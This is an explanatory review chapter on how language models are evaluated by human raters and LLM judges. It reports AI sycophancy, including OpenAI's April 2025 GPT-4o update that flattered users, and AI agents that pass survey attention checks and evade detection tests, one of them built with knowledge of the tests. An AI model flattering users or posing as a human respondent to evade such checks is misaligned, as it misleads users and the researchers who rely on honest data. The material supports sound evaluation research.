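To repeat a study, a second team needs to know what the first one did. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 for *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, the largest manual review of recent papers on this question. They checked each paper against 20 criteria, such as whether it gave the raters' instructions, and expected most studies to meet 15 or 16. The median paper met 7, only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20.

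Nearly all the papers (98%) named the qualities that people judged, 85% gave the number of items and 77% gave the number of raters. But only about half included the instructions or explained why they chose those qualities. Of the papers, 29% mentioned payment and 11% mentioned a decision from an ethics review. Only 9% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

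Among papers that reported these numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 items, too few to reliably detect the small differences between good chatbots.

Mei and colleagues coded the papers leniently, giving credit for any information on a point. A paper that mentioned paying its raters could get credit without stating an amount. This makes the gaps look smaller than they are. However, the coders treated a criterion that did not apply the same as one the authors had ignored, which makes the gaps look larger. For example, authors who did all the rating themselves had no payment to report. The coders looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper.

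The research team's own agreement was modest. On five trial papers, the three assistants matched the two lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. After that, a single person coded each paper, though a lead researcher rechecked 105 of them. The team's paper gives different figures, 73% and 0.54, in a paragraph it offers as a model of good reporting. Errors on this scale could change one paper's count by several criteria, but they are unlikely to explain why the median was 7 when the researchers expected 15.

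The review covers only evaluations of longer free text, such as summaries, stories and dialogue, and leaves out translation and computer code. It also can't show how companies document studies they never publish.

### Data sheets, checklists and preregistration

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for recording how an experiment was run, including who the raters were, which answers they could give and whether they judged outputs one at a time or compared them. ReproHum's labs used it to plan their repeats. It helps a second team run the same study, but it can't make a weak study reliable. Although labs in the 2025 round had detailed information from the original authors, only three of the six experiments fully reproduced the original ranking of the systems.

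Authors can also fill in the form too vaguely. Belz and colleagues found that authors may think they have included every detail when their description can still be misunderstood. They suggest asking an outsider to fill in the form from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck. This takes extra time, but it tests the description in a way the authors can't.

Checklists are more common because conferences can require them. The main language technology conferences introduced one in 2022 that, much like the NeurIPS checklist, asks about instructions, payment, consent and ethics approval. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect on reporting in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. They used an AI model to extract 2,667 tasks done by human raters or annotators and calculated what share of the relevant details each paper gave. The model matched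 the researchers' agreed answers about as closely as individual researchers matched each other.

Reporting improved steadily until 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly, with no large jump. This doesn't prove the checklist was useless, since there was no comparison group and the earlier NeurIPS checklist may already have changed habits. Across the whole period, only 34% of tasks came with published guidelines and 19% with information about training. Studies that evaluated models gave consistently fewer details than those that built datasets.

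Some authors also treat the checklist as a formality. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the forms that EMNLP 2025 published for 3,214 papers. In the main track, 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. Length is a crude test, because a short answer such as "We collected no personal data" can be complete. Contradictions are harder to excuse. In 15.5% of main-track forms, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it, for example by saying that they had used no data or code but had documented them. The conference could prevent this by disabling the follow-up questions after a "no", as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

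Preregistering the plan would make it harder to pick a preferred rater or invent an attention check halfway through the study. In the experiment on definitions, it would have fixed in advance whether an error counted if one rater saw it or only if both did. It wouldn't catch a randomisation bug or explain a confusing question. Mei and colleagues did not include preregistration among their criteria, so their review can't show how many teams do it.

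Teams that publish their instructions should include the rules they worked out for borderline cases. Lee and colleagues go further and have raters record their discussions, so that outsiders can see how a convention arose. If authors had also released the items and every rating under an anonymous rater code, other researchers could have found several of the flaws that ReproHum discovered only by asking for files.

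The main objection is that all this slows down research on systems that may be obsolete within months. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably put speed first when models change quickly, but want them to state what they left out. A company that compares two drafts of a chatbot and discards one within days doesn't need a full data sheet. The objection is much weaker for a published claim, because the team already knows nearly everything it would have to write down. Reconstructing the details later takes longer, and by then the student who ran the study may have left with the files. A model's retirement doesn't prevent a reproduction, because the second team can show its raters the saved answers.

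## Can raters tell a correct answer from a convincing one?

A second team can reproduce a study's mistake along with its result. In the earlier ibuprofen example, Answer B was friendly and well laid out, but its maximum dose of paracetamol was 2 grams too high. If most people don't know the right dose, any new group of raters will probably prefer Answer B too. Their ratings accurately measure what people approve of after a minute or two of reading, but not whether the answer is true or good for the patient.

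Psychologists can partly explain why raters mistake convincing answers for correct ones. Statements that are easy to understand tend to feel true, and a good overall impression of something influences how people judge its individual qualities (the halo effect). Elangovan and colleagues, who review this research, also cite an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

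### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters can tell a correct answer from a convincing one, using models that are now obsolete. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, such as summaries and how-to guides. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did. As an attention check, some responses answered a different question from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a response less accurate.

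In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
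| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in the cautious texts three times as often as in the authoritative ones, whereas the researchers reported them half as often, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 texts per row, so even the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem can easily explain why crowdworkers reported so few errors in the authoritative texts. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

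The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both texts for seven kinds of error, which is too little time to look up much.

Later studies have tested related effects rather than repeating this experiment exactly. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 people without medical training rated answers written by doctors or by an AI model. Physicians had labelled each AI answer as accurate or inaccurate. Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI answers from the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

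*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that when a response was fluent and well structured, evaluators filled in its gaps and resolved its contradictions themselves. Once it seemed useful overall, they were less likely to check its facts and dates. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels stating who had written a comment also influenced judgements of faulty arguments, and that they influenced people more than language models. Hiding the source removes this influence, but a confident tone can still sway raters.

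### Length and layout

People seem to prefer longer answers, but only up to a point. Raters in the 2023 experiments liked longer texts until the texts became repetitive. The annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language models, favoured the longer of two answers when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. In the human preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only about three words longer on average, but this could be because the two tendencies offset each other.

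The evidence on formatting is thinner. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators preferred a version with headings, bullets and bold text in 57% of 60 verdicts. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the result is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students compared pairs of answers that were identical except for an added surface marker. Their average ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. People can evidently ignore decoration when they see that the substance is the same, but answers usually differ in substance too, and raters then have to work out whether the one that looks better is better.

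A preference for length could be a problem in medicine. Experts' answers to the questions in *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, so raters who reward length would penalise a model for writing as briefly as a clinician. Some evaluations now correct for length. Arena uses style control, and HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, reports a length-adjusted score, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

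### Answers that agree with the rater

A *sycophantic* AI system tends to agree with its users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, whether they judged hypothetical situations or talked to the model themselves.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with reliability in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth was the default. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly agreeable version and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

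Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.7 on a five-point scale for respect, and the strongly agreeable one 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the others. Their ratings of the default and strongly agreeable versions didn't differ significantly, although the default was right nearly seven times as often under pressure.

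This doesn't show that people prefer false answers, because participants discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and the researchers measured accuracy on a separate test. Participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or only the way the model expressed it. But a company that chose between the four versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most reliable one.

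People like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. In most conditions, participants found the responses warmest at the middle level, where the AI affirmed their view but still gave a balanced analysis. They noticed sycophancy much more at the two levels above it. Mild agreement may therefore distort ratings more than gross flattery, because raters are less likely to recognise it. Warning raters may not be enough to prevent this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot without making it less influential.

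### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

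Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the checks before release measured. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

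A larger test would probably have given the same result, because users really did like the model. OpenAI's test measured whether people liked it over a short period, and the company treated this as evidence that the model was good for them. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favoured the update.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when user tests looked good, and to add sycophancy evaluations to its checks. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates together with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would adjust its training methods and the model's instructions.

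The commitment to block launches is the most important of these, but OpenAI didn't say how many uneasy testers it would take to block one. A trial phase would help only if the company asked volunteers about more than whether they liked the model. The problem also persisted. The default version in Naveed and Fain's study, an OpenAI model from 2026, agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. Training on human approval may also make wrong answers more persuasive, since Hosking and colleagues found early signs that such training makes models more assertive.

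### What experts add

Hiring experts as raters helps because they are better at noticing errors, but they still miss many. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people read mammograms with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones.

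In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that three quarters of them considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Four errors are a small sample, and the physicians were answering messages rather than grading a model. But paid raters have less reason to be careful than doctors who sign a reply to a patient.

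HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, uses experts in a more structured way. It involved 262 physicians and divides the judgement of each answer into criteria, which a grader marks as met or not met. For *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 of the physicians, usually two for each criterion and answer. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but much of this could be chance because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is just under 0.4. HealthBench's own evaluation reports lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%, probably because it used a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

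Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so the disagreement wasn't mainly between strict and lenient doctors. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disagreement. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement is largely inherent in the task. They may be right, but the unexplained 81.8% also includes careless mistakes, which they could have separated out only if physicians had marked the same cases twice.

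The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when medicine had no settled answer. Evaluators could therefore reduce some disagreement by adding details such as a patient's age or medication to the question, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Different groups of experts may also reach different verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, had 90 mostly junior physicians and 45 more senior ones mark the same answers. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. A team that reports "physician-rated" results should say how much experience its physicians had and in what fields.

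### When the work is beyond the raters

Models increasingly do work that would take a specialist hours, and checking it is slow. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' work with human professionals' work on tasks that took a professional seven hours on average. Each comparison took more than an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model could take about 2,000 hours, or less if an expert ranked several pieces of work at once.

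Even these experts were partly judging appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy but lost mainly because of formatting errors. Appearance matters in professional work, since a client has to be able to read the slides, but the ranking doesn't show which model makes fewer mistakes. Removing the models' names also didn't fully hide their identities, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

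In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. When choosing between two documents, the lawyers preferred the one meant to be better 67% of the time. They were encouraged to take up to 20 minutes per comparison, but the median was just under two. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which the better document was shorter. About two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. This estimate assumes that being longer helps a better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Longer legal analysis may be better, but a lawyer who spends two minutes on a comparison will notice length before a missing exception.

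A simple model shows when reliance on surface cues becomes dangerous. One of two answers is wrong but more convincing. A rater notices the error with probability *q* and then chooses the correct answer. If she doesn't notice it, she chooses the convincing one with probability *c*. The chance that she chooses the correct answer is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − c)

With *c* at 60%, raters who notice 30% of errors choose the correct answer 58% of the time, and raters who notice only 10% choose it 46% of the time. A majority prefers the correct answer only if raters notice more than one error in six. In Hosking and colleagues' authoritative texts, crowdworkers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers' rate implies, so ordinary raters can miss too many errors to meet that threshold. When they do, adding more raters only makes the company more certain of the wrong result.

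A pharmacist can look up a dose of paracetamol in seconds. But if a chatbot proposes a treatment for a combination of rare diseases that no rater has seen, raters may spend days researching it and still not know whether the answer is correct.

### More time, smaller questions and planted errors

The 2023 experiment showed that allowing raters to look things up isn't enough. A company could require raters to link to a source for every claim they approve, and pay them for the time this takes. Checking works best when raters have something to compare the text with. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer of such a note may know what the doctor said or be able to find out. Omissions were harder to catch because a reviewer has to think of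 what isn't there. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in.

Splitting answers into checkable parts has a mixed record. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers also scored documents against detailed criteria written by experts. These scores favored the better document only 54% of the time, compared with 67% when lawyers simply chose between documents, and scoring took more than twice as long. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents of different quality got the same score. This is evidence against using checklists to measure overall quality, at least with these criteria. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because the documents differed in depth and precision rather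 than in planted mistakes, and because part of the advantage of simple choices was associated with document length.

Separate criteria also let evaluators decide how much each one counts. In *WHBench*, an answer loses five points for failing one of the safety criteria but only one for a formatting fault, so good layout can't make up for dangerous advice. Writing the criteria is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) mentions a financial benchmark with 15,656 criteria for 928 tasks. Yang and colleagues used existing criteria and still needed lawyers' time worth about $48,500, much of it donated.

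The most informative check is to include answers whose errors are already known. The chatbot company could have pharmacists insert wrong doses into 100 answers and see how many its raters catch. If raters catch 30%, roughly the rate in the study of patient messages, and wrongly flag 2% of answers known to be correct, the company can estimate the true error rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarms) / (share caught − false alarms)

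When the raters flag 6% of the chatbot's ordinary answers, the estimated error rate is (6 − 2) / (30 − 2), or about 14%. This estimate is rough because, with only 100 planted errors, the share caught could be anywhere from 21% to 39%, which puts the true error rate between 11% and 21%. The company should test each version of the chatbot separately, since raters may catch fewer errors in the more confident one. It should also tell raters the correct doses afterwards.

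Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself, in which case even 14% would be too low. The pharmacists can make planted errors harder to spot by copying mistakes that earlier versions of the model made, but they can't do this for questions where they don't know the right answer.

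## Can AI models replace the raters, and have they done so unnoticed?

A pharmacist can check perhaps a few hundred chatbot answers in a week, while a language model can check a million overnight. Many teams therefore use a language model, known as an *LLM judge*, to grade answers automatically. Raters can also hand their paid task to a chatbot, and the researchers may never find out.

### Setting up a judge and checking it

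To set up a judge, the chatbot company would write a prompt containing the patient's question, the two answers, the instructions it gave its raters and the permitted verdicts. It would show the judge each pair in both orders, since language models can also favour an answer because of its position. It would then compare the judge's verdicts with those of human raters on a few hundred pairs they had already rated. It would also compare the raters' verdicts with each other, because the judge can't agree with all of them when they disagree among themselves.

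Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). Their collection of 20 datasets, JUDGE-BENCH, contains over 70,000 items that people had rated, including translations, summaries and conversations with chatbots. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, the human raters' original instructions wherever these were available.

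Agreement with human raters depended heavily on what the models were judging. On tasks where raters chose between categories, GPT-4o's average kappa was only 0.28. It was 0.84 for judging whether responses followed ordinary instructions, but about −0.2, worse than chance, for the DICES safety ratings. People don't agree well about those conversations either. Models often refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones. Random verdicts would pull kappa towards zero but can't explain a negative value.

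On graded scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that models and non-experts both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people less on model-written text, which is what most teams want judged, than on human-written text. The researchers take this as a sign that models favour their own kind of writing. That may be right, but the datasets of model-written text could also be harder to judge.

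### A test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace a team's human raters, which an average kappa does not. Under this test, a model can stand in for a rater if it matches the other raters about as well as that rater does. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

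Suppose three raters and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. The company leaves out rater A and checks, for every answer, whether A or the judge agrees more with B and C. It then does the same for B and for C:

| Rater left out | Judge closer to the other two | Rater closer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 76 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 84 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 86 |

The middle column is always the same because, with yes-or-no labels, a rater can be closer only when all three raters agree and the judge gives the other label.

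Ties count for both sides. Against B, the judge is therefore at least as good on 90 answers and B on 94, which puts the judge four points behind. Because a judge is much cheaper, the test lets it fall behind by a certain margin: 10 points if the raters are crowdworkers, 15 if they are skilled annotators and 20 if they are experts. But the gap has to be *significantly* smaller than the margin. The standard error of the gap is four points here, so for crowdworkers

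t = (4 − 10) / 4 = −1.5

This narrowly misses the threshold of about −1.7. The judge also falls short against C (−1.1) but beats A (−2.9). To pass, it must beat at least half the raters after a correction for multiple tests. It has beaten one of three, so the company should keep its crowdworkers.

If the three raters were doctors, the margin would be 20 points, and the judge would beat all of them with the same ratings. The margin depends on what raters cost, not on how serious a mistake would be, so the test is most lenient in fields such as medicine, where a wrong label may do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat a larger share of raters when the stakes are high, but here the judge already beats all three, so the company would have to choose a smaller margin instead.

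In their experiments, at least one of six models passed on each of nine datasets out of ten, given the right prompt. But results could vary within a dataset. With photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A team should therefore test a judge separately on every question it will answer.

### How newer models do

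The original test requires the same raters to judge every item, which large crowdsourced studies can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes all three inventors of the original, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. A model passes if the results give confidence that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%.

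They tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably too high, because the best of up to five prompts is likely to have done well partly by chance. With at least one prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. With the standard prompt, every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on datasets about persuasion and loneliness.

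One dataset of photographs came with correct labels, so the researchers could check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

On DICES, four judges passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latino raters. A company that relied on the pooled result would have missed these failures. The pooled result is also weak evidence because raters' agreement on DICES is only 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test. When raters hardly agree, even a judge that answers at random can pass.

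Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more optimistic. The three researchers, along with 13 models and 165 crowdworkers, classified texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed best among themselves, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. People and models tended to disagree about the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one study, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

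The comparison somewhat favored the models. The researchers had not trained for the task or discussed difficult cases, so a trained coding team would probably have set a higher standard. They had also drafted most of the rules with help from GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that suits language models. However, they got similar results for three studies with the original rules.

### What a judge saves and what it cannot supply

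Cost is the most obvious reason to use an AI judge. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 100 examples rated by crowdworkers cost $40.98. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, more than the $68.75 they paid local students. An AI judge also doesn't tire after 20 pairs. But it stays consistent only while the model stays the same, and a company can change or retire the model before anyone repeats the study.

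The best argument for using a judge may be that it could spare people from reading descriptions of abuse, as the workers in Kenya had to. But toxicity and safety were among the subjects on which the JUDGE-BENCH models agreed least with people and refused most often. Somebody would still have to read a sample to check the judge, though reading a few hundred passages in total would do far less harm than reading 150 a day.

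The check is only as good as the human ratings, though. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 answers contain a wrong dose and that raters catch 30% of them, or 42. A perfect judge would flag all 140, disagree with the raters on 98 answers and get a kappa of 0.42. A judge that missed the same errors as the raters would get a kappa of 1, and the company would choose it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test also can't detect errors that models share with people. The company should therefore check its judge on answers with planted errors, as it would check its raters.

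Few papers give readers enough information to notice this problem. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read used LLM judges, and a fifth of these relied on a judge alone for some qualities. Studies that used human ratings to validate a judge didn't describe those ratings noticeably better than other studies did.

A judge also can't represent anyone. If the company runs a model on 4,000 pairs, the margin of error will be small, but it will apply to what the model would choose on similar pairs, not to what patients would. Running it 200 times does not produce 200 raters. If the claim is that "people prefer the new chatbot", the company still needs people, though perhaps fewer of them. Calderon and colleagues cite several ways of correcting a judge's results with a smaller set of human ratings. A simple version is

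corrected result = judge's result on all pairs + (people's result − judge's result) on the pairs both rated

If an AI judge prefers the new version in 62% of 10,000 pairs, human ratings of 400 of those pairs can be used to correct that figure. If the judge preferred the new version in 63% of the 400 and the human raters preferred it in 57%, the judge's figure was 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected figure is 62 − 6 = 56%. The human raters still have to be a good sample of the patients.

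### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

All this assumes that people, rather than language models, produce the ratings. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to write text. That estimate came from a single summarising task, the kind of work where workers are most tempted to use a chatbot. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that, a year later, a third of online survey takers said they had used such tools to answer questions.

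Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using AI. This count is a poor measure of how common AI use is, because it leaves out cases that researchers missed. The most frequent clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work. Neither proves AI use, yet 17 of the 44 had rejected workers' submissions. Six had kept the suspect answers without marking them. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

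Raters who only click on the better of two answers leave no writing to check for signs of AI use, so the chatbot company would have even less evidence than these researchers.

### Synthetic survey respondents

In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that he had built an AI agent that completed whole surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. In the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concludes that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

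Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed less than this, because an agent that can complete a survey when given a link may still be unable to keep up an account on a platform that checks identities and devices and compares behaviour across surveys. They also object that he withheld his code, which makes his results hard to check, though publishing it would have helped cheats. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

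The best measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they had watched take the survey in person. Several tests were useless because too many real people failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked and applied them to seven platforms:

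| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Each platform had between 76 and 205 respondents, so the figures in the middle are hard to tell apart, but Mechanical Turk clearly stands out. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for it at the end of July 2026. Some respondents who failed the tests may have looked up or pasted answers, while the tests may miss people who only ask a chatbot for help.

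A study funded by Prolific gave lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots, because they were of poor quality, whereas real chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more reliable. Both studies nevertheless suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

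Surveys that anyone can open are probably more exposed than any of these platforms. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey shared through clinics, professional groups and social media. It received 32 responses in its first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, most of which the researchers suspected were AI-generated.

### How well the countermeasures work

Many researchers ask participants not to use AI, or prevent them from copying and pasting. Both measures help somewhat. But in a later study by Veselovsky and colleagues, up to 24% of participants used a language model even when asked not to, as Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. In their own pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. One answer included the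 words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

Detection tests work well against agents that weren't built to defeat them. The five tests that Zhang and colleagues chose caught every commercial agent working from simple instructions and every agent that outside experts had designed without seeing the tests. When a person helped one of the commercial agents, the tests caught only two thirds of the completed surveys. They never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. For now, that cost helps protect low-paying surveys, but it offers much less protection to an expert study that pays $100 an hour, and the cost of running agents is likely to fall.

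Researchers should vary their tests and keep them secret until the study is over. They should also try the tests on people they have watched in person, as Zhang and colleagues did, to avoid accusing honest participants. The surest method is to supervise raters live. Rilla and colleagues recommend this, but warn that it requires staff and reduces privacy. The chatbot company could supervise a few dozen of its 200 raters and check whether their choices differ from those of the rest.

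### What hidden substitution does to the results

Suppose that 80 of the company's 200 raters, about the share that failed the tests on Mechanical Turk, let the same model choose for them. The 120 real raters are evenly split between the two versions, but the model picks the new one 70% of the time. The company's result is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%

and it announces that people prefer the new chatbot. Something similar happened on a small scale in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who asked respondents how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. The average rating on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspected AI responses, it fell to 1.22.

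The substitution would also make the ratings look more reliable. If two people choose the same answer 65% of the time, and the model matches a person equally often but always agrees with itself, overall agreement rises to 71%. The margin of error would be too small, because the 80 copies of one opinion are not independent. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that written answers by language models were more alike and more positive than those people had written before ChatGPT existed, especially when they described social groups. A study of prejudice could therefore underestimate it.

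Reweighting can't correct the sample, because a model can enter any age. If it enters 67 in a study with too few older raters, reweighting may count its choices six times. Planted errors can also mislead the company, because a model may detect a wrong dose that most of the raters would have missed, making the raters look more careful than they are.

The company would be misled again if it used these ratings to validate an LLM judge based on the same model. The judge would match real raters 65% of the time and the hidden model-generated ratings every time, for an average of 79%. It would therefore appear to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

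## When should a study measure what people do instead of what they say?

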